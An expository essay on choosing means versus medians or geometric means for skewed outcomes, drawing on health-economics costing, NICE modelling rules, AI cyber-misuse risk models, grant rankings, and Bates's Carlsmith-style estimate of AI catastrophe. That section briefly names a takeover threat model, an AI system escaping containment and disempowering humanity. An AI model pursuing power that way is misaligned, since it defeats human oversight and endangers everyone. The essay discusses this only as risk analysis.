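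A decade later, Mihaylova, Briggs and colleagues (2010) covered 97 papers on methods in *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs*. They say health economists widely accept that policy makers need the mean, and they recommend ways to estimate it. With several hundred patients in each group, and possibly thousands, they recommend simple methods based on the bell curve, because the average of a large sample nearly follows one even when individual costs do not. The analyst should still check that the result does not depend on a handful of huge bills. In smaller samples, the analyst can fit a skewed distribution or transform the data, and then test how far the result depends on that choice. Mihaylova and colleagues do not yet recommend more complex models for wide use.

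Anyone who analyses the logarithms of costs has to convert the result back to a mean in money, which is easy to get wrong. Converting the average logarithm straight back gives only the geometric mean. The factor that turns this into the mean depends on the spread, which can differ between treatments. In the trial of the two operations, the mean is 1.16 times the geometric mean for resection but 1.01 times for hysterectomy, so applying one factor to both groups would give the wrong saving.

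### The case for reporting medians and outliers separately

A letter in the BMJ's online responses to *How should cost data in pragmatic randomised trials be analysed?* (2000) objects that the mean of highly skewed costs is counter-intuitive and misleading. Its writer argues that applying a trial's mean elsewhere assumes that very expensive patients will be as common and as costly there as in the trial. A few such patients also make the mean so variable that a trial can miss a real difference. The writer would rather see the full distribution, a median or a mean without the outliers, and separate figures for how common the outliers are and what they cost.

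A trial's mean cost may not apply to a hospital with a different mix of patients. Suppose that 95% of patients in the trial cost £600 on average and the other 5% cost £4,400, which makes the mean £790. A hospital that expects 10% of its patients to be in the expensive group can use the two group averages to work out its own mean, £980, but it could not do so from the £790 alone. It still has to combine the two groups to set a budget. If it budgeted £600 per patient and only noted the expensive group separately, it would be 24% short even with the trial's mix of patients.

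The variability is harder to remove. An analyst who leaves out the expensive patients gets a more precise estimate, but of a different quantity, and the payer is still just as uncertain about the total bill.

Another correspondent defends trimming (excluding patients with abnormally long or costly stays) because many countries use it when they compare hospitals or set payments. Trimming makes sense for comparing how hospitals treat ordinary patients, and the English reference costs cited in the letter list the excess costs of trimmed cases separately, so the money is still counted. But trimming is a bad way to estimate a mean, and Mihaylova and colleagues reject it because it was meant to protect estimates from contaminated data, whereas a very large hospital bill is usually a true value.

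A third letter gives an example in which a rank test is useful. Two groups of 151 and 210 patients had average hospital stays that differed by only 0.1 days, and a t test found no significant difference. The rank test gave P = 0.03, and the odds that a patient from the first group stayed longer than one from the second were 1.31 to 1. The letter suggests that this might matter if the second group's hospital had made a special effort with discharge planning. A manager who wants to improve care could follow that up, even though the difference in means gives no reason to change the budget for beds.

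None of these replies helps if the underlying costs are wrong. Graves, Walker and colleagues (2002), in *Cost data for individual patients included in clinical studies*, examined the costing methods in 45 trial-based evaluations and argued that statistical analysis cannot make up for inadequate costing.

### Averaging the results of a simulation

Trials are often too short to show what a treatment will cost over a patient's lifetime, so health economists build models that project costs and health into the future. They want the average of the simulated results, because a single run with each input set to its best estimate can give a different figure.

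Suppose a drug costs £1,000 at the start of each year a patient is alive, and the annual risk of death is either 10% or 30%, with equal probability. Patients will need the drug for an average of 10 years in the first case and 3.3 years in the second, so the expected cost is the average of £10,000 and £3,333, or £6,667. Fixing the risk at its mean of 20% gives an average of five years and a cost of £5,000, which is a quarter too low. The answers differ because the average length of treatment is not a linear function of the risk.

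NICE, the body that advises England's National Health Service on which treatments to fund, has made this official practice. Under its current manual, the preferred estimate of cost-effectiveness should come from simulations where possible, unless the model is linear. Companies must justify relying on single runs. They must report each option's expected cost and expected health benefit, with the benefit measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. They must also estimate the net cost to the health service so that it can plan its finances.

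NICE wants the spread of results as well as the mean. In its manual, it asks for the probability that a treatment is worth its cost if the health service will pay £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. NICE last reviewed the manual on 31 March 2026 and has updated it to reflect a change in this threshold.

Averaging a model's outputs doesn't correct for inputs that are the wrong statistic. NICE asks modellers to give each input a distribution that represents uncertainty about its mean. If a modeller enters the median cost of a hospital stay, every simulated budget will be too low, and so will their average.

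Practice still falls short of the manual in places. *Probabilistic analysis*, the documentation for one technology appraisal model, explains that the main result came from a single run because simulations took too long and the appraisal needed many scenarios.

### Deciding on the mean under uncertainty

The argument from the total budget justifies averaging over patients, but it does not fully justify averaging over simulations, because each simulation is a different guess about the whole population. In the drug example, all the patients face the same unknown risk of death. A health service with 10,000 of them will spend either about £100 million or about £33 million, and treating more patients won't bring the cost per patient any closer to £6,667.

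That second average needs a separate argument, which Claxton (1999) gives in *The irrelevance of inference*. He holds that a health service should choose the treatment with the higher mean net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Net benefit puts health and money on one scale. If K is what the service will pay for a unit of health, the net benefit of switching treatments is K times the average health gain, minus the average extra cost.

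*Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, a statistician's blog post about Claxton's paper, explains the reasoning. The health service must give patients one treatment or the other. If it keeps the old treatment because the new one's advantage is not statistically significant, it accepts an expected loss for no good reason. A patient loses as much from wrongly keeping an old treatment as from wrongly adopting a new one of the same net benefit, so it shouldn't matter which is current practice.

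Under this rule, if patients in the back-pain trial do equally well on either treatment, the payer should choose the exercise programme. It saves £148 on average, even though P = 0.32, and with no other evidence, the chance that it really is cheaper is about 84%. If exercise had been the usual care and general practitioner care the new treatment, a cautious payer would have kept the exercise programme because of the same non-significant result.

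Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, restate the principle that someone forced to decide should pick the option with the highest expected utility, whatever the P value. The blog post concedes that a health service is sometimes free to wait for more evidence, and waiting is worth more when a decision would be expensive to reverse. Claxton's rule also assumes that the payer values gains and losses in proportion to their size. This is reasonable for a national health service that makes many such choices, but less so for a single large gamble, for the reasons Buchak and others give.

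### Which AI forecasts this applies to

The budget argument also applies when someone has to pay for a large number of AI-related events. Suppose a company uses an AI agent for 100,000 programming tasks a year. Half the tasks cost less than $0.50, but a few run for hours, so the mean is $2. The company needs a budget of $200,000, but a budget based on the median would be only $50,000. A bank that refunds victims of voice-cloning fraud also needs the mean, as does an insurer with thousands of policies against such fraud.

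But forecasting is harder for the bank than for a hospital. A hospital can usually assume that next year's patients will resemble those in the trial, whereas criminals with better tools may make very large frauds more common. The dissenting letter's advice is therefore more useful for AI losses than for surgery. A modeller should report the overall mean alongside the frequency and average cost of extreme cases, so that a reader who expects more of them can recalculate the total.

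A forecast of the bank's total bill also involves both kinds of average, one over frauds and one over possible futures. In each simulated future, the bill is the number of frauds times the mean loss per fraud, so the budget argument requires a mean there. The number of frauds and the effectiveness of the criminals' tools vary between futures, and only one of those futures will happen. Whether the bank should plan for the mean over all of them depends on Claxton's argument, and therefore on whether the bank could absorb the bill in the worst one.

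The budget argument does not apply to the date when AI systems will automate AI research, because that will happen at most once and there is no total over many cases to budget for. The same is true of a single catastrophe that would affect everyone together. A government may still be right to use the catastrophe's expected harm, but it has to justify that choice by expected utility.

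## Reporting expected harm and expected benefit in AI risk and cost-effectiveness models

Modellers who estimate AI risk usually report expected harm as their headline number, and those who compare AI safety grants report expected benefit per dollar. Both are means, which modellers choose because someone will use them in further calculations. A regulator adds up the losses from several kinds of attack, a grant-maker divides a project's benefit by its cost, and a government multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the number of lives at stake.

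### Adding up harm across kinds of attack

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets out how to calculate the expected harm that AI adds through cyberattacks. For each pathway, or type of attack, the expected harm is the number of attacks multiplied by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the harm per success. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed across pathways.

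Suppose phishers make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm is $10 million. With AI they make 20,000 attempts and 3% succeed, which raises it to $30 million. Ransomware gangs make 200 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage, for an expected harm of $20 million. With AI they make 250 attempts and 6% succeed, which raises it to $30 million. AI therefore adds $20 million through phishing and $10 million through ransomware, or $30 million in total. The subtractions and the final sum would not be valid with medians, and even with means the multiplication is exact only if the three inputs are independent.

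*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that regulators and AI developers can compare an estimate of expected annual damage with a risk threshold they have set. Such a threshold treats a guaranteed loss of $1 billion and a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as equally bad. A regulator who is more worried about the second needs a separate limit on the probability of very large losses.

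### From experts' guesses to an expected loss

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and others, presents nine models, each with expected annual losses as its headline number. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the model's inputs would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete certain hacking tasks. For each input, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. To cover all the scenarios, the modellers also had a language model produce estimates in the roles of five different specialists.

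People asked for a best guess tend to give the mode, and the paper warns that combining modes across experts and inputs produces a number with no clear meaning. The modellers therefore fit a distribution to each expert's answers. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use the PERT distribution, a smooth curve that peaks at m between a minimum a and a maximum b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. If an expert's best guess is 20 gangs and the fitted range is 10 to 120, the mean is 35.

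The computer picks one expert at random, draws every input from that expert's distributions, calculates the loss and repeats. Keeping each expert's answers together can make a large difference. Suppose one expert expects 10 successful attacks at $1 million each and another expects 100 at $10 million each. The average of their totals is $505 million. Averaging the number of attacks and the cost per attack separately, then multiplying, gives only $302.5 million, because the expert who expects more attacks also expects each one to cost more.

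The main charts show the mean loss with AI divided by the mean loss without it. The error bars cover the middle half of the simulated losses with AI, on the same scale. For the human experts, the mean lies above the top of the error bar. This is normal for a very skewed forecast, though it looks like a plotting mistake. In the fraud example with s = 2, the middle half of the losses runs from $2.6 million to $38.5 million, and the mean is $73.9 million.

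A narrower range can also move the mean in the opposite direction from the best guess. In two of the scenarios, espionage by elite state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected loss falls when attackers get the best AI available at the time. According to the paper, this happens because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and because it often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges for attacks with AI than for attacks without it. In the PERT example, suppose the best guess with AI rises from 20 gangs to 25, but the range shrinks to between 15 and 40. The mean falls from 35 to 25.8, so anyone who saw only the means would think AI had reduced the number of gangs by about a quarter.

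The modellers describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

### Ranking projects by benefit per dollar

Grant-makers compare projects by how much good each dollar does, and the ranking can depend on whether they use the mean, the median or another quantile. Suppose a funder with $1 million must choose between two fraud-prevention projects.

| Project | Fraud prevented | Median | Mean |
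|---|---|---|---|
| Training for bank staff | $2m, $3m or $4m, equally likely | $3m | $3m |
| Research on detecting cloned voices | $0.5m (60%), $2m (30%) or $40m (10%) | $0.5m | $4.9m |

The training has six times the median benefit of the research, but the research has the higher mean benefit. There is an 80% chance that the training would prevent more fraud than the research. A funder who makes many independent grants and wants to prevent as much fraud as possible should still pick the research.

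That choice depends heavily on the 10% chance of preventing $40 million. If the true chance is 5%, and the worst outcome is 5 percentage points more likely instead, the research prevents $2.9 million on average and the training ranks higher. People who rank projects by their means need to know how much of each mean depends on a guess like this.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned models of programmes that bring people into AI safety research. The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years, which weight a year of research by factors such as how relevant the work is. The benefit of a programme is the expected number of these years with the programme minus the expected number without it. Cost-effectiveness is this benefit divided by the expected cost.

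Among the programmes for professionals, a social event at a machine learning conference cost $5,200 and had an estimated benefit of 150 research years, or 29,000 per $1 million. A competition to detect hidden flaws in AI models cost $65,000 and had an estimated benefit of 26 research years, or 390 per $1 million. The gap is large enough to remain even with a lot of error in the inputs, but the inputs are very rough. According to *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which covers the programmes for students, most of the assumptions were second-hand and followed "a short moment of thought". The social event's return would also be hard to maintain at a larger scale. Spending $1 million would mean holding about 190 such events, and the later ones would probably attract many of the same people.

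Dividing expected benefit by expected cost can give a different answer from averaging the ratio of benefit to cost. Suppose a programme always produces 100 research years but is equally likely to cost $1 million or $4 million. Its expected benefit divided by its expected cost is 100/2.5, or 40 years per $1 million. The average of the two possible ratios, 100 and 25, is 62.5 years per $1 million. A funder who has promised to run the programme whatever it costs should use 40, while one who will spend exactly $1 million, and can buy as much of the programme as that pays for, should use 62.5.

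Another objection is to ranking projects by their estimated means at all. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* reports Noah Haber's argument that GiveWell is exposed to the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to be one whose estimate is too high. Suppose two programmes would each prevent $10 million of harm. The funder measures one precisely, but its estimate for the other is equally likely to be $5 million or $15 million. If it always picks the higher estimate, it will choose the poorly measured programme only when that programme's estimate is too high. On average, it will expect to prevent $12.5 million of harm but will actually prevent $10 million.

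Haber recommends basing decisions on a lower bound, such as the 20th percentile. This would penalise uncertain programmes, but it would also rule out almost any project that will probably fail. The voice-cloning research has a 20th percentile of $0.5 million, which would not change even if its best outcome were $40 billion. It seems better to correct the estimate before taking the mean. A funder who knows that similar programmes usually prevent about $10 million in harm should move an uncertain estimate of $15 million most of the way towards $10 million.

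Most percentiles are uninformative for a project that will very probably have no effect. Rethink Priorities has built a simulation model that compares spending on global health, animal welfare and reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), partly to test the claim that anyone who maximises expected value should put existential risk first. One user found that an AI misalignment project costing more than $10 billion had no effect in over 99.6% of simulations. The median and 99th percentile of its effect are therefore both zero. Only the mean distinguishes the project from doing nothing, but in a run of 10,000 simulations that mean would depend on fewer than 40 nonzero results.

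*Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* argues for spreading money across causes because models are imperfect and each extra dollar spent on a cause tends to do less good than the last. It also notes that projects within a cause differ greatly in their risk of having no effect and their risk of doing harm. A ranking by expected benefit should therefore include both probabilities for each project.

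### When the unknown quantity is itself a probability

So far the uncertain quantity has been an amount, such as dollars lost or fraud prevented. In many AI risk models it is the probability of a single event. Suppose a company thinks the chance that an AI system will fail disastrously this year is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, depending on whether the system has a particular flaw. The arithmetic mean of the two is 10.05%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 1.4%.

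The company should use 10.05% for a single decision whose costs are proportional to the harm. If a failure would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $100,000 if the system is sound and $20 million if it is flawed. The average is $10.05 million, so protection that removes the risk for $5 million is worth buying. If the company used 1.4% instead, it would calculate an expected loss of $1.4 million and turn the protection down. If 1,000 companies were in this position, each with an independent 50% chance of having a flawed system, about 100 would have a failure, rather than the 14 implied by 1.4%.

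The geometric mean doesn't even give consistent probabilities. The chance of no failure is either 99.9% or 80%, and the geometric mean of those is 89.4%. Adding the 1.4% chance of failure gives only 90.8%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) fixes this. Converted back to probabilities, the result is about 1.56% for failure and 98.44% for no failure. But a company that used 1.56% would still turn down protection it should buy.

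The mean is not enough if the company faces the same unknown risk repeatedly. Suppose it runs the system ten times, and the flaw is either there every time or never there. The chance of getting through all ten runs without a failure is

½ × 0.999^10 + ½ × 0.8^10 = 55%.

Plugging the mean risk into the same calculation gives a 35% chance of ten safe runs (0.8995^10). This is much too pessimistic because each safe run is evidence that the system is sound, which lowers the risk on the next run. If every earlier run was safe, the risk falls from 10.05% on the first run to 8.9% on the second and 2.5% on the tenth. Using the geometric mean instead gives an 87% chance, which is too optimistic.

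If the company instead used a different system each time, and each had an independent 50% chance of a flaw, the 35% would be correct. A modeller therefore has to decide whether the exposures share an unknown risk, as with inputs that several grants share.

In either case, the expected number of failures in ten runs is about one if the company continues after each failure. The company can budget from the mean risk if it can absorb any number of failures, but if one failure would bankrupt it, it needs the probability of surviving all ten runs.

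### Dissolving the Fermi paradox, and then AI risk

The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean became a public dispute after an essay applied a method from the search for alien life to AI risk. The Fermi paradox is that the universe looks lifeless, although common estimates imply it should contain many civilisations. Those estimates multiply factors such as the number of suitable planets and the chance that life begins on one. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, argues that we could easily be alone, given the uncertainty in these factors. In their method, a computer picks a published estimate of each factor at random, multiplies the estimates, and repeats this many times.

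Suppose the galaxy has a billion suitable planets, and the chance that any one of them produces a civilisation is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a million billion. In the first case there will be about a million civilisations, and in the second there will almost certainly be none. The mean is half a million, but there is an even chance that the galaxy is empty, so someone who held these beliefs should not be surprised to find no aliens.

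Bates used this method in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI system. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk at 15%. It adapted a model by Joseph Carlsmith that breaks the path to catastrophe into six steps and multiplies their probabilities. The steps include developers finding it hard to make an AI system pursue the goals they intended, and a misbehaving system gaining enough power to disempower humanity. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each step. The computer then picked one person's answer for each step at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

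The result was very skewed, because a low answer lowers the product much more than a high answer can raise it. Six steps at 60% each give an overall risk of 4.7%. Changing one step to 10% lowers the risk to 0.8%, but changing it to 100% raises the risk to only 7.8%. About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates's headline number was the geometric mean of the odds, 1.6%, and Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Bates also said that "means are misleading" for chains of very uncertain probabilities.

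Critics replied that a funder deciding what to do needs the arithmetic mean of the simulations, which was about 9.6%. The choice mattered for the contest because the Future Fund had given 3% as an example of a figure that would lead to a major change in its plans, and only the 1.6% figure was below that.

The critics are right about the probability of catastrophe. The Fermi argument also depends on an arithmetic mean. In its example, the chance of an empty galaxy is almost 100% in one case and almost zero in the other, and averaging the two gives the even chance. The mean number of civilisations is misleading there because the question is whether there are any. In Bates's simulations, each result is already the probability of catastrophe, so the equivalent step is to average those probabilities.

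Allowing for uncertainty spread out Bates's results but didn't lower their average. Multiplying the ordinary averages for each step gives 9.7% without any simulation, almost the same as the simulated mean, because the mean of a product of independent inputs is the product of their means. Bates compared the 1.6% with a figure of 18.7% that ignored the uncertainty, which makes it look as if allowing for uncertainty removed most of the risk, but the 18.7% came from multiplying the geometric means of the odds for each step.

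### Mixing answers from different people

The method also combines different people's answers, which can distort the average. Suppose an optimist gives each of the six steps a 20% chance and a pessimist gives each a 95% chance. Their overall risks are 0.006% and 73.5%, which average 36.8%. If each step's probability is instead drawn at random from either person, the average falls to 3.6%, because most simulated futures contain several of the optimist's answers. The cyber risk modellers avoid this by drawing all the inputs from one expert at a time.

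In a discussion of the essay, Bates calculated what happened if each person's answers stayed together.

| How the six answers are combined | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Picked from different people | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Kept together for each person | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Keeping each respondent's answers together nearly doubles the arithmetic mean. Whether that is better depends on why the answers are correlated. If AI systems that are easy to align would also be easy to contain, the correlation is real and the model should keep it. If some people give high or low numbers to every question, mixing answers from different people could remove some of that bias. Bates acknowledged that the method is fragile when the steps are correlated, but thought the correlations in the survey were too weak to overturn the conclusion.

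There is also a reasonable case for using the geometric mean of odds to pool several people's forecasts of the same event. But once a funder has settled on a set of possible values for the risk and a probability for each, the chance of the event is the arithmetic mean of those values, weighted by their probabilities.

### What it means to live in a low-risk world

Bates's claim about low-risk worlds depends on how a modeller divides up the possibilities. If an event has a 10% chance of happening, one modeller could assign a 10% risk to every possible world. Another could assign a 1% risk to half the worlds and a 19% risk to the other half. A third could say that the event is certain in 10% of worlds and impossible in the rest, so that the typical world has no risk. The mean is 10% in each case, but the median and the geometric mean change with the description. Almost any unlikely event can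 therefore be described in a way that makes "we probably live in a low-risk world" true.

The division is useful if someone can find out which kind of world they are in and would act differently as a result. The company with the possibly flawed system would pay $5 million for protection if it had to decide now. If it could test for the flaw first, it would buy protection only if it found the flaw and otherwise accept an expected loss of $100,000. Its average cost would be $2.55 million, so the test is worth up to $2.45 million. The mean risk of 10.05% isn't enough to calculate the test's value, because the test would be worthless if the risk were known to be exactly 10.05%.

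This supports Bates's main recommendation that funders should spend much more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low. Bates thought the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power. The survey can't show how much such research would be worth, though, because it measures how far people disagree. If two people both answer 50%, one may think success depends on luck that no research could predict, while the other may think the problem is either easy or nearly impossible and that a few years of work would reveal which.

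## Checking how much of a mean comes from the tail

Most of the expected benefit of the voice-cloning research in the previous section comes from a 10% chance of a great success. A model's rare outcomes usually have the least evidence behind them. A modeller can check how much a mean depends on them by measuring the tail's share of the mean, then replacing the tail with a different one, then capping the outcome. The first check needs only the simulated results, but the other two also need some judgement.

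### The share from the top 5% and the top 1%

The share of the mean that comes from the top 5% of outcomes is the sum of the largest 500 of the 10,000 simulated results, divided by the sum of all 10,000. Using the largest 100 instead gives the share from the top 1%. If every outcome were the same size, the two shares would be 5% and 1%.

For a lognormal forecast such as the fraud loss, there is a formula. Weighting the bell curve by the size of the loss moves it s to the right, as in the calculation of the mean. The share of the mean from outcomes more than z standard deviations above the centre is therefore the area of the shifted curve beyond z:

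share = Φ(s − z).

The top 5% starts at z = 1.645, the top 1% at 2.326 and the top 0.1% at 3.09.

| Share of the mean from | s = 0.4 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of outcomes | 11% | 26% | 64% |
| Top 1% | 3% | 9% | 37% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 14% |

The scenario with the poisoned ranking algorithm belongs in the first column. Its 10th and 90th percentiles imply an s of about 0.4 if the losses are lognormal, so its mean depends fairly little on the tail. When s = 2, the largest ten of 10,000 runs contribute 14% of the mean. Rerunning the simulation with new random draws would then typically change the mean by about 7%, compared with about 1% when s = 1.

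A low share does not rule out a problem with the model, because the calculation uses the model's own tail, which may be too thin. If a modeller gives every input a triangular distribution with a firm maximum, the share will be low because the maximums rule out extreme results.

### Swapping the tail

To test the tail itself, keep every outcome up to the 95th percentile and replace the rest. The usual replacement is a Pareto tail, in which the chance of exceeding a loss falls as a power of the loss. In the fraud example with s = 1, the 95th percentile is $51.8 million, and the chance of losing more than x (in millions) becomes

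5% × (51.8/x)^a.

The exponent a sets how heavy the tail is. Each doubling of the loss divides the chance of exceeding it by 8 if a = 3, but only by 2.1 if a = 1.1. Losses in the tail average 51.8 × a/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1, and their mean is infinite otherwise.

Losses below $51.8 million contribute $12.2 million to the mean, regardless of the tail exponent. Larger losses have a 5% chance. If the exponent is 3, they average $77.7 million and add $3.9 million, which makes the mean $16.1 million. If the exponent is 1.1, they average $570 million and add $28.5 million.

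| Tail above the 95th percentile | Median ($m) | 99th percentile ($m) | Mean ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lognormal | 10 | 102 | 16.5 |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 10 | 89 | 16.1 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 10 | 116 | 17.4 |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 10 | 151 | 20.0 |
| Pareto, exponent 1.1 | 10 | 224 | 40.7 |
| Pareto, exponent 1 | 10 | 259 | infinite |

The mean changes little until the exponent gets close to 1, and then it changes very fast. Whether this matters depends on the decision. The $4 million system that cuts any loss by 30% is worth buying with every tail in the table. If it cost $6 million, it would be worth buying only if the mean loss were above $20 million, which requires an exponent below 1.5.

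An analyst can't tell from a simulated average that the true mean is infinite, because the average of 10,000 numbers is always finite. With an exponent of 1, the average keeps rising as the analyst adds runs. Going from 10,000 runs to a million would typically add about $12 million.

### Capping the outcome

Another way to find a problem is to count every loss above a ceiling as equal to the ceiling, then recalculate the mean as the ceiling rises. Unlike trimming, this keeps the extreme runs in the average. Here are the capped means for four versions of the fraud forecast, in millions of dollars.

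| Ceiling on the loss | Lognormal, s = 1 | Lognormal, s = 2 | s = 1 with Pareto tail, exponent 1.1 | s = 1 with Pareto tail, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 16.0 | 27.1 | 16.4 | 16.5 |
| $1 billion | 16.5 | 56.4 | 21.4 | 22.5 |
| $10 billion | 16.5 | 71.3 | 25.4 | 28.4 |
| $100 billion | 16.5 | 73.8 | 28.5 | 34.4 |
| None | 16.5 | 73.9 | 40.7 | infinite |

When plotted against the ceiling, the mean in the first column is flat almost from the start, while the mean in the second climbs a long way before levelling off. With an exponent of 1.1, the mean eventually levels off, but it is still only $31 million at a ceiling of $1 trillion, which is more than any firm could lose. With an exponent of 1, the mean never levels off, because every tenfold rise in the ceiling adds another $6 million. An analyst who only checked ceilings up to $100 million would see almost no difference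 between the first forecast and the last.

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) applies a similar test to a decision instead of a mean. William Nordhaus, an economist who built some of the first models of climate policy, imagines planners who ignore any earthquake with less than a 1% chance of happening in a year and conclude that nobody should build within 100 metres of a fault. They repeat the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. In many cases the distance will barely change. If it changes a lot but eventually settles, Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, he calls this strong tail dominance, and there is no best distance to choose.

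### Why data seldom settle the tail

Making an unstable mean reliable takes a great deal of data on extreme outcomes. Suppose the firm had 1,000 comparable annual losses on record, 50 of them above the 95th percentile. The standard error of a Pareto exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of tail observations, so an estimate of 1.5 would have a 95% range of about 1.08 to 1.92. The mean is $47 million if the exponent is 1.08 and $18 million if it is 1.92. Even this range would apply to next year only if criminals kept using the same tools.

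Health economists have far more data than this and still have trouble estimating means. An analyst with a sample of patients can average their costs directly, or fit a lognormal and use the formula for its mean. Briggs, Nixon and colleagues (2005), in *Parametric modelling of cost data*, compared the two methods in simulations, using theoretical distributions and three large sets of real costs. The direct average was always unbiased, though somewhat less precise than the formula when costs were lognormal. When costs were not lognormal, the formula could "perform appallingly". Briggs and colleagues generally prefer the direct average, especially when the sample is too small for detailed modelling.

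The lognormal formula can overestimate or underestimate the mean, and more patients would not fix either error. Suppose half of all patients cost £10 and the other half cost £1,000. The mean is £505, but the geometric mean is £100 and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 2.3, so the formula gives about £1,400. The very cheap patients widen the spread of the logarithms, and under the formula that wider spread implies a long tail of expensive patients who don't exist. For the treatment that costs £500 for nine patients in ten and £10,000 for the tenth, the formula gives £1,010, while the true mean is £1,450.

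This should worry AI modellers, who can rarely average real losses. When they fit a lognormal to a median and a 95th percentile, they are using the method that did badly, and they have less data to fit it with.

Trying several distributions and keeping the one that fits best is of limited help. Richard Nixon and Simon Thompson fitted lognormal and log-logistic distributions to medical costs, including versions with an extra parameter. In *How Sensitive Are Cost-Effectiveness Analyses to Choice of Parametric Distributions?*, Thompson and Nixon (2005) investigated whether the choice could change a trial's conclusions. Mihaylova and colleagues report that these studies did not confirm that a better fit gives more reliable conclusions, possibly because the more flexible curves follow a few extreme patients too closely. In *Healthcare Cost Regressions*, Jones, Lomas and Rice compared 14 ways of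 modelling the full distribution of English hospital costs and found that none was clearly best.

A curve can fit the tail badly and still get a good overall score, partly because most of the data lie in the middle of the distribution. For example, it can fit 950 of 1,000 losses very well but miss the 50 largest. With a tail exponent of 1.1, those 50 account for 70% of the mean.

*Semi-parametric modelling for costs of health care technologies* (2005) warns that models that fit the data equally well can give very different answers. It proposes a method related to the tail swap, which fits a flexible distribution to the main body of costs and a generalised Pareto distribution, which can have a light or heavy tail, to the highest costs. This prevents patients with ordinary costs from determining the tail, but the analyst must still estimate it from only the patients with extreme costs.

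### Weitzman's dismal theorem

For some catastrophes, no realistic amount of data would be enough to show how much of the mean comes from the tail. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that uncertainty about the spread of outcomes can by itself make a tail heavy enough to outweigh all other outcomes.

If the firm in the fraud forecast doesn't know s, it might give a 90% probability to s being 1, 9% to 2 and 1% to 3. The mean losses for these values are $16.5 million, $73.9 million and $900 million, so the overall mean is $30.5 million. About 30% of that comes from the 1% chance that s is 3. If s had no upper limit, and the probability of large values fell only as a power of s, the mean would be infinite, because e^(s²/2) grows faster than any power of s.

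Weitzman models humanity's consumption about two centuries from now as a multiple C of today's. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less, and in his model it is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a unit is worth four times as much as it is today if consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much if consumption falls to a hundredth of today's. He wants the average value of a future unit because it determines how much people should give up now to protect the future.

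In the basic case, the logarithm of C follows a bell curve. If people know the spread of that curve, the average value of a unit is finite. But if they have to infer the spread from past observations, and their prior sets no firm upper limit on it, as Weitzman assumes, their forecast becomes a Student t distribution. This looks much like a bell curve in the middle, but its tails shrink only as a power. The value of a unit grows exponentially as the logarithm of C falls, which is faster than the probability shrinks, so the average is infinite. More observations make disaster less likely, but no finite number of them makes the average finite.

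To get a usable number, Weitzman sets a floor on consumption, the point at which civilisation as we know it would end. He links the floor to how much people would pay to reduce the risk of reaching it. If they value avoiding that end at 100 times current consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and a unit of consumption there is worth 10,000 times what it is worth today. A one-in-a-million chance of ending up at the floor then adds 0.01 to the average. If they value avoiding it at 1,000 times current consumption, the floor is about 0.1%, a unit there is worth a million times what it is worth today, and the same chance adds 1.

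Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem", the average grows without limit as people put a higher value on avoiding the end of civilisation. Nobody knows what that value should be, so a modeller who cuts off the tail gets a finite number that depends mainly on where the cut is.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem needs special conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. He also objects that Weitzman's way of valuing consumption near zero implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies actually accept some tiny risks of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive.

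Nordhaus also looked for heavy tails in economic history. He collected data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, and found that it fell by at least 15% in 11% of ten-year periods. He fitted a Pareto distribution to these falls, using the ratio of output before the fall to output after it. The exponent was 4.22 for all the falls together, and 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75, for falls of more than 70%. According to Nordhaus, the average in Weitzman's argument is infinite only when risk aversion exceeds the exponent by more than one, and he thinks people are not that risk-averse.

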